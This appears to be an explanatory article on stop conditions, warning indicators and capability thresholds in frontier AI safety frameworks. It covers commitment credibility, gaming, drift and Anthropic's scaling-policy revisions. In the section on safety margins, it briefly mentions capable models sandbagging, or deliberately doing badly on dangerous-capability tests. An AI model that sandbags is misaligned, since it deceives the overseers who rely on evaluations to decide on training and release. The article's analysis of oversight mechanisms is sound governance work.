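# Stop conditions and warning indicators in AI developers' risk policies

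## What stop conditions and warning indicators are

Stop conditions and warning indicators are rules that AI developers and lawmakers write in advance in case a model turns out to be dangerous. A stop condition, also called a bright line or red line, forbids training, release or a particular use once a stated condition holds. A warning indicator is a measured sign of rising risk that triggers a review, a report or closer monitoring, but does not by itself require anything to stop. Both mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

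Companies keep most of these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on how a developer tests its models for severe risks and responds to them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023. The frameworks commonly cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates them as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. It also says that little is known about their effects, because most frameworks are recent, outside checks on compliance are few, and no standardised external audit exists.

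### Why the threshold comes before the model

A rule's trigger is the condition that sets off its response. In most frameworks the trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the framework requires a response. Developers set these thresholds before they have a model that reaches them, mainly because protections against misuse or theft can take a long time to build. A company that starts building them only after a worrying test result will have a finished model before its protections are ready. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, adds that safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

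The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a more political reason. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can agree to the same conditional promise, since the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development if necessary until they are. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse, detecting misuse, or protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would copy).

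The delay clause makes an if-then commitment a stop condition that ends once the safeguards are in place. In practice, developers split the rule into two thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "enabling capability" threshold, which triggers a closer assessment, followed by a threshold for acceptable training or deployment, which the developer applies to the residual risk that remains after adding safeguards. A capability test can therefore trigger more work, but holding a model back depends on a judgement about how well the safeguards perform.

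Writers use these terms loosely. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) uses "conditional red lines" for thresholds that require stronger protection but do not in themselves require a stop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the red line to arms control and humanitarian law, where it marks a risk so intolerable that states ban its source outright. Only the arms-control sense matches a stop condition.

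### The six parts of a rule

Every stop condition or warning indicator has six parts: what the developer measures, how it does so, what value triggers the rule, what must happen then, who decides, and how someone can waive or amend the rule.

All six are clear in the policy of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as METR reproduces it. Magic measures coding ability at the end of a training run with LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. The value is 50 per cent accuracy. Once a model passes that mark, Magic must have a full system of dangerous-capability tests before it develops the model much further, and it halts development if the tests are not ready. The engineering team determines whether a model has passed the mark and must report it immediately to the company's leadership and board. The board can raise the mark, with input from outside security and AI safety advisers.

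Other frameworks are less tidy, and a weak part can undermine a strong one. The "how", for example, depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model may do badly on a test because the testers prompted it poorly or because it has learned to refuse such questions, so two developers with identical thresholds but different elicitation in effect have different rules. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later manage.

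A threshold's value can change without any change in its wording if the baseline it is measured against moves. Some developers compare a model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023. Others count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both approaches. A fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are careless, and a marginal one permits "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and the total grows large.

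OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept residual risk, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the decision to its board or the board's risk committee. Waivers often take the form of an escape clause. The Carnegie Endowment suggests wording that would let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building more capable models. Developers routinely amend their policies, and California's Senate Bill 53 regulates this lightly, requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. METR quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in December 2025, and its index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1.

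### Precision and force

The labels "hard" and "soft", which people often use to sort these rules, mix two separate properties. One is how precise the trigger is, or how little room it leaves to argue about whether the condition holds. The other is how forceful the response is. A rule can be high on either property and low on the other, as four company policies in METR's comparison illustrate.

| | Response: testing, review or report | Response: stop |
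|---|---|---|
| **Precise trigger** | Naver evaluates a system ahead of its quarterly schedule when performance has risen sixfold | Magic halts development if a model passes 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench and its dangerous-capability tests are not ready |
| **Vague trigger** | Amazon re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance" its capabilities | Microsoft pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot "sufficiently mitigate" |

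Naver sets an exact figure, and reaching it leads to an earlier test and perhaps a meeting. Microsoft gives no figure, but its promise is the most restrictive in the table. A law against releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" would belong in the same cell as Microsoft's promise.

When a trigger is vague, outsiders cannot easily check whether a company should have acted. For example, it is hard for anyone outside Microsoft to establish that the company should have found a risk it could not mitigate. Magic's trigger is easier to check because anyone with access to its models could run LiveCodeBench. Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in biological-weapons thresholds. They say it describes a real concern but is not quantified enough to enforce consistently.

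The response can be vague too. xAI sets numerical limits for deployment, but the same document reserves the right to "balance various factors when making deployment decisions". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes both passages. Whether the limits are a stop condition depends on which passage takes precedence when they conflict. Responses also vary widely in strength across the industry. In the survey by Bengio and colleagues, they range from engineers documenting their results at NVIDIA's lowest tiers to ending development at Meta's highest.

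### What a rule can measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the two best-known thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). Neither threshold is a stop condition. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute at most a useful first filter, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less compute and many large models are harmless.

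Most frameworks use capability, which is closer to the danger. Jackson and colleagues stress that capability is still a source of risk and not the risk itself, since harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that one model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind describes how much extra harm would follow.

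Residual risk is what a regulator would ideally limit, and it is much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm along each route of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the expected annual harm with the model minus the expected annual harm without it. They then multiply this by a factor for how the model is released, which is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for weights that anyone can download. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 1 per cent success rate and $2 million of harm per success give an expected harm of $20 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent adds $10 million, or $5 million if restricted access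 has a factor of 0.5. A rule could cap this adjusted figure, but the inputs are hard to estimate. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical limit, and Bengio and colleagues observe that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power.

A rule can also be triggered by actual harm, such as deaths, financial losses or reported incidents, which is firmer evidence but arrives late. Such a trigger is nearly useless for harms that could be sudden and irreversible, which are the ones frameworks concentrate on. The Carnegie Endowment does see a place for reacting to events when damage builds up through many small incidents, which if-then commitments handle badly.

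### What a rule can stop

A rule may forbid training, internal use or release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

Stopping a model's release does not prevent its theft, which is one reason to stop training as well. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required protection against misuse, and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security. Internal use falls between training and release, and rules cover it less often. A developer can use a finished model for its own research well before any customer sees it. Senate Bill 53, however, requires large developers to describe how they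 review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### One test result under three rules

Suppose a developer recruits 200 novices. Half get the model with its refusals removed and half get only the internet, and everyone attempts a harmless laboratory task that resembles a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment proposes approximations of this kind because the real experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. The developer measures uplift, which here is the difference between the two groups' completion rates. If 19 of the 100 people with the model finish the task, compared with 5 of the 100 without it, uplift is 14 percentage points.

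As a stop condition, the rule might be that the company does not release the model or train a stronger one if uplift reaches 20 points. At 14 points, the rule places no restrictions on the company.

A warning indicator might require the safety team to report to the board within two weeks, and repeat the trial every quarter, if uplift reaches 10 points. If uplift is 14 points, the board receives the report and may postpone the release or approve it immediately. Either choice would comply with the rule, even if uplift were 40 points.

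A developer can combine stop conditions and warning indicators in a ladder of thresholds. At 10 points of uplift, the team reports to the board and runs a second trial with stronger elicitation. At 15, the company may not release the model until an outside red team (testers who play the attacker) has tried and failed to get past the safeguards. At 20, the company stops both release and further training. The result of 14 points passes the lowest threshold, so the testers train the model further on laboratory protocols, give it better tools and try again. Uplift is now 17 points, so the release has to wait for the red team. The 10 points between the lowest and highest thresholds are the safety margin, the distance between the point where a developer acts and the point it must not pass.

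The 14-point uplift is an estimate. With groups of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 23 points, so the true uplift could be below the warning level or above the stop level. This result would block the release if the stop condition used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the middle figure.

The developer could also switch to a harder laboratory task, so that fewer people in either group finish and uplift drops to 8 points with the model unchanged. This is gaming, which means technically meeting a rule by changing the measurement, classification or wording while the risk stays the same. Or the board could raise the stop threshold from 20 points to 22 one year and to 25 the next, with a plausible reason each time. This gradual loosening of a rule through small reinterpretations, waivers or amendments is called drift, and it can happen without anyone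 breaking the rule in force at the time.

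## The arguments over credibility, gaming and drift

A company that wants to continue despite its own stop condition can break the rule, amend it, or decide that the condition has not been met. Most of the theory about these options predates frontier AI and comes from work on bargaining, monetary policy and the drafting of laws.

### Whether a promise to stop will hold

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Without this right, a company would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't hold it to its word. Similarly, a developer that nobody can hold to its safety framework will struggle to make a believable promise, even if it is sincere.

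Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related difficulty, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best once other people have acted. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand there, dams become the sensible policy, and people who foresee this build anyway. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices a breach, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested a two-year delay before new monetary or fiscal rules take effect.

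A stop condition is easier to adopt than to follow. When a company adopts one, the stop is far off and the company gives up little by promising it. By the time the condition is met, the company has paid for most of a training run, and a model capable enough to reach a danger threshold is probably also its most valuable product.

A small model shows what this does to a rule. Let G be the company's gain from proceeding, B the cost of openly breaking the rule, and A the cost of amending it first. The company keeps its rule as long as

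G < the smaller of B and A

Suppose a stop would last five months and cost $60 million a month in lost sales, so that G, the total loss, is $300 million. Breaking the rule would cost $1 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and resignations. Amending it would take a board meeting, a blog post and a week of bad press, which together would cost $50 million. The company therefore amends the rule and proceeds. Doubling the cost of a breach to $2 billion would not change that decision, because amending would still cost $50 million. The rule can hold the company back for about 25 days, the time it takes for lost sales to reach the cost of amending.

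Making the rule more expensive to amend helps. If the company needed consent from an outside body that would demand concessions worth $400 million, it would keep the rule. Kydland and Prescott's delay works differently. If amendments took effect only after a year, amending the rule would recover none of the five months of sales, so the company would have to either stop or openly break the rule.

Current law does little to deter a developer from breaking its framework or amending it. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can change its framework first and publish its justification afterward. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher compares that penalty with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The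 deterrent is therefore mainly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to predict.

The best reply to this argument is that a company acting alone may be right to keep its policy easy to amend. It writes its thresholds before it has seen the model, so some of them will be wrong, and a rule that nobody can correct would hold back harmless models. Competition strengthens the case. Schelling's bargainers usually bind themselves to stand firm so that the other side gives way, whereas a lone developer with a stop condition binds itself to give way. Rivals who believe the promise have, if anything, more reason to keep going. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a similar point to TIME about the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, saying that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

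This reply supports promises that depend on what rivals do, or laws that bind every developer. It gives much weaker support to a unilateral promise that the company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome, because outsiders may already have relied on it.

### How early a rule has to act

Even a company that intends to stop has to decide how far below the danger point to do so. Suppose a model's true capability must never pass 80 on a 100-point scale. The company tests the model every T months. Between tests, capability grows by g points a month through further training and better tools. Each test score equals the true capability plus a random error with standard deviation σ.

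The company has to allow for what the model will gain before the next test, which is g × T. It also has to allow for the chance that today's score came out too low. For one-sided 95 per cent confidence, that allowance is 1.645 standard errors. Adding the two gives the safety margin:

margin = g × T + 1.645 × σ

If scores rise 4 points a month, tests run every 3 months and the standard error is 5 points, the company needs a margin of about 20 points, with 12 for growth between tests and 8.2 for measurement error. It therefore has to act at a score of 60 to be confident of staying below 80.

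Acting that early causes false alarms. A model with a true capability of 60 would reach 72 by the next test, which is within the limit, but it has about an even chance of scoring above the action point. A model at 65 would reach 77, also within the limit, and would score above the action point 84 per cent of the time. Even a model at 55 would do so in about one test in six.

If the company must stop when the alarm goes off, it halts about five months before capability would reach 80. At $60 million a month, those five months are worth $300 million, the gain in the earlier example, so a cautious margin adds to the pressure to amend the rule.

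Halving the standard error would cut the margin to about 16 points, but would take roughly four times as many test tasks or participants. Monthly tests would cut it to about 12 points, but would make false alarms more likely. For a model that has stopped improving 8 points below the action point, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19 per cent with quarterly tests and 46 per cent with monthly ones.

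The 20-point figure also assumes that growth is steady. If growth over a quarter varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, the two sources of error combine to a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and the margin rises to about 25 points.

A test can miss part of what a model can do, and its standard error doesn't account for that. This is the main complaint of Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, though the series presents its authors' views and not the institute's. They argue that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability, yet several developers treat it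 as the model's actual level. They insert the missing qualifications into the companies' own sentences, so that Google DeepMind's models that "pose risks" become models that the company assesses to pose risks.

Capable models may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. These errors all understate capability, so averaging more tests does not remove them. If the tests miss 10 points of capability, the company in the example needs a margin of 30 points. No margin protects against a danger that nobody tests for. Collman and colleagues observe that Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it had left out no threat carrying substantial risk, but excluded highly persuasive models because it did not understand them well enough.

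Collman and colleagues propose that developers estimate the total risk before and after safeguards, including risk from causes nobody has identified, and halt when it exceeds the expected benefits. One objection is that such estimates would be guesses, especially for biological weapons, where evidence is so scarce. They answer that an honest estimate would show wide uncertainty, and that publishing it would let others criticise it. This is a good reason to publish the estimate but a weaker reason to base a stop condition on it, since a company under commercial pressure could adjust a guess even more easily than a test score. Their point about missed capabilities holds even if the estimate is a poor basis for stopping, and they credit Anthropic with partly addressing it by watching for precursor abilities before a threshold is reached.

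### Precise limits and vague standards

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, gives the standard account of when precision in law is worthwhile. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because the requirement is set before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to apply and to predict. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

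Frontier models are few and differ from one another, which seems to favour standards over rules. But Kaplow's argument relies on a court to decide what a standard requires, and under most frameworks the company decides this for itself. Deciding only after the conduct is also a serious drawback when the harm is irreversible.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text, but no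 independent body could settle the matter before release.

Google had a similar dispute that month over its promise to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". An updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that users had probably already been using the new model.

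Precise limits are open to a different kind of gaming. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where central banks had hoped to steer the economy by targeting measures of the money supply. His remark became known as Goodhart's law and is now used as a general warning that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

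A developer wants high scores on almost every test, but low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. It can lower those scores without making the model less useful, by prompting it less skilfully or choosing a harder task. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He added that Anthropic had not, in his view, made unreasonable calls as a result.

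This is a third way to escape the rule, so the model above needs a third cost, R, for deciding that the trigger has not gone off. The company keeps its rule only while G is below the smallest of B, A and R. If the wording is vague, R may be only $10 million, and making the rule harder to break or amend then won't help. It may even make matters worse, because a company that cannot openly change a rule has more reason to skew its test results.

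Precision raises R, and it also makes gaming easier to detect. When people game a precise limit, results gather just below it, as some governments' reported deficits have done at the European Union's 3 per cent limit. A single result just below a limit, such as the 49 per cent that an xAI model scored against a limit of 50, proves little, but a pattern across several results is stronger evidence. If ten models scored within five points of a limit, and each was equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more would fall on the permitted side only about 1 per cent of the time. Anyone with the published scores could run this check, provided the limit is a number and not a phrase such as "material increase".

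A drawback of precise limits is that a model scoring just under the limit passes, however worrying the rest of its behaviour, whereas a careful reviewer applying a standard could still hold it back. Developers can reduce this problem by using several tests, keeping some of the questions secret and letting outsiders run the tests, each of which also makes it harder to engineer a low score.

### Small concessions and open repeal

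Schelling illustrated drift in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. NASA's engineers repeatedly waived limits on the space shuttle in much the same way.

The commitment model shows why a company might prefer to raise a threshold in small steps. Suppose the bad press from an increase costs $1 million multiplied by the square of the number of points. Raising the threshold by 20 points at once costs $400 million, more than the $300 million the company would gain. Ten increases of 2 points reach the same threshold but cost $4 million each, or $40 million in total. This assumes that critics respond much more strongly to large changes than to small ones. Critics could remove the saving by comparing every new version with the original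 text instead of the previous version.

Many small amendments are honest corrections, however. Open repeal at least makes it clear to everyone that the protection has gone, while people may still take reassurance from a rule that has drifted. Collman and colleagues noticed that by March 2025 Anthropic had deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That deletion attracted far less attention than the company's open repeal of the pause promise itself in 2026.

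In July 2026, NPR stations reported on a review of whether such changes form a pattern across the industry. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) refers to the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

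Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, all but xAI had weakened or voided promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors, and OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. The reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. Neither had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

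Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. It also reports that Mistral, which received the lowest grade, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. Both points matter more for the grades than for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. However, the finding rests on less evidence than the headlines suggest. The summary attributes it to "reviewers", but the detailed text attributes the judgements on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. The index also does not show how many promises each company changed, or by how much.

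### Whether AI progress offers a clear line

Schelling thought some limits resist erosion better than others. In war, for example, "no gas" is a simpler rule than "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom. Some critics of AI red lines doubt that AI has an equally simple rule. They argue that capability improves in small steps and unevenly across tasks, so people are still arguing about definitions when the model goes on sale. They cite agents that browse the web and run code with little supervision. Earlier proposals treated such access as a line developers should not cross, but companies now sell it as a feature.

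The figures from the safety-margin example partly support them. The difference between two test scores, each with a standard error of 5, has a standard error of about 7. A developer would need to see a rise of nearly 12 points, or three months' growth, to be 95 per cent confident that a model had improved at all. A developer that releases a new version every month will rarely see a clear jump between versions.

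A rule can set a clear limit even where danger does not change suddenly. Drivers can tell whether they are above the speed limit, for example, although danger does not jump at that speed. Some defenders of red lines would apply them to developers' actions, such as training above a set amount of computing power or releasing a model without certain tests, because outsiders can verify these actions more easily than a model's capabilities.

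Other critics object to warning indicators. They argue that a warning restrains nobody if the review can end in approval whatever the test showed, and that each warning a company ignores makes the next easier to ignore. Defenders usually reply that a warning creates a record, so a board that releases a model despite a clear warning will find that decision harder to explain to a court or a legislature. This only works if someone outside the company can learn that the warning was triggered.

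### What experts would make mandatory

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists how binding a threshold should be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the paper, whose authors also come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They invited 379 people, most from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any. A separate public consultation drew 45 responses.

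| Proposed response | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are not possible | 0.83 |
| Apply a strict rule, such as no deployment, if a system exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |

Support was weaker for compulsory stops tied to risk estimates. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral result in the last row mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so the strong support for pausing at red lines is less informative than it looks. The more general statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development averaged only 0.50, with some of the widest disagreement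 in the survey.

Participants agreed much more about who should set thresholds. They gave their lowest rating (−1.43) to the idea that AI companies alone should set them, and their highest (1.56) to the idea that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also expected companies to play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and accepted that Goodhart's law applies (1.20). Private-sector respondents were less worried about the limits of model evaluations, rating that concern 0.67, compared with 1.46 among other respondents.

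The sample was small, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made participants more likely to accept them. It also predates the models and framework changes of 2025 and 2026.

### Combining warnings with stops

In the safety-margin example, the two kinds of rule could be combined by having a score of 60 trigger monthly tests with a standard error of 2.5 instead of a stop. The margin then shrinks to 4 + 4.1, or about 8 points, so the company can wait until a score of 72 before it stops. That is two months before capability would reach the limit instead of five, and the cost of stopping early falls from $300 million to $120 million, plus the cost of the extra tests. This saving depends on the monthly tests being compulsory, because waiting until 72 is no longer safe if the company can skip them.

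In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), Pistillo, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing loosely worded capability thresholds with precursory capabilities. These are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do a dangerous task. Because they appear earlier, they could serve as "penultimate redlines". Standards bodies would maintain a shared list so that every company tested for the same skills.

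If the company found one of these skills, it would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. It would pause development or deployment unless it could show that the model was unable to do serious harm or that the company had the model under control. This reverses the default under an ordinary warning indicator, where the company continues unless someone decides to stop it.

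Pistillo sets out the main objections to a standard list of skills. Researchers may understand capabilities too poorly to agree on a list, and models may improve faster than anyone can update it. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. It might be simpler to define existing phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" more tightly. Pistillo replies that companies could start with the skills they already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and let the standards bodies extend the list later.

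False alarms are another problem. Many harmless models will also have the skills that a dangerous model must have, so companies would have to write many safety cases. Pistillo accepts that today's safety cases are closer to best guesses than to the guarantees expected in aviation or nuclear power. An outside list would make the trigger harder for a company to amend or reinterpret on its own. But the company would still judge its own safety case unless a regulator or an independent reviewer took over that decision.

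## Anthropic's promise to pause training, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The early versions contained a stop condition under which the company would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to delay only in certain competitive situations. In November 2026, it delayed training its next model, though it was not required to.

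### Safety levels and the implied pause

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day, which might give someone trying to build a weapon some information, but little they couldn't find with a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and higher for later.

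Each level required its own safeguards against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to have them ready before it trained or released a model at that level. So if a model in training turned out to have ASL-3 abilities while the company had only ASL-2 security, Anthropic had to pause training until its security met the ASL-3 standard. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called this an implicit requirement of the system.

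From the start, the policy said that in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

Version 1.0 was unusually specific about testing. It required Anthropic to test for the next level's abilities whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months regardless, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute counts efficiency as well as raw computing power, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed should still be below the danger level with six times as much effective compute. Like the safety margin calculated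 earlier, this buffer had to cover both growth between tests and measurement error. Since the next test was due at fourfold growth, a factor of 1.5 was left for error.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed its lapses from the first year on its policy updates page. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer matters much more than the three-day delay, because without it, passing a test gives a company little basis for assuming that the next, larger model is safe to train.

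### Longer intervals and a narrower security standard

Anthropic responded to these lapses partly by changing the rules. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer and a requirement to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. In their place, Anthropic promised to match the effort that attackers would probably make and to informally estimate how further scaling would change the results.

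In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests and stopped stating a safety margin. Each change is defensible alone, but they work badly together because a longer interval requires a larger margin. In the earlier example, where scores rose 4 points a month, a company testing every three months needed a margin of about 20 points, and one testing every six months would need about 32. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger, so a much larger model would still get an early test. The longer interval mattered mostly for improvements to models that Anthropic had already trained.

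Version 2.0 also turned one trigger for stronger safeguards into a warning indicator. Version 1.0 had required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for those safeguards, so version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and faster preparation.

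Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. The new version also made the pause more explicit. If a model needed better security than Anthropic had, the company would not train other equally or more capable models until that security was in place. However, a footnote gave Anthropic more room to lower its safeguards. It might do so if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

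Anthropic revised its policy twice in the spring of 2025, shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model released with ASL-3 protections, on 22 May. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, Anthropic recorded that it would no longer keep its promise to define each level's tests by the time it developed models of the level below. That promise would have required tests for ASL-4 by the time Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, which happened less than eight weeks later. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in levels, and promised instead to review its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. Version 2.1 also added thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

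Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and changed the ASL-3 security standard that the new model would have to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. It now excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

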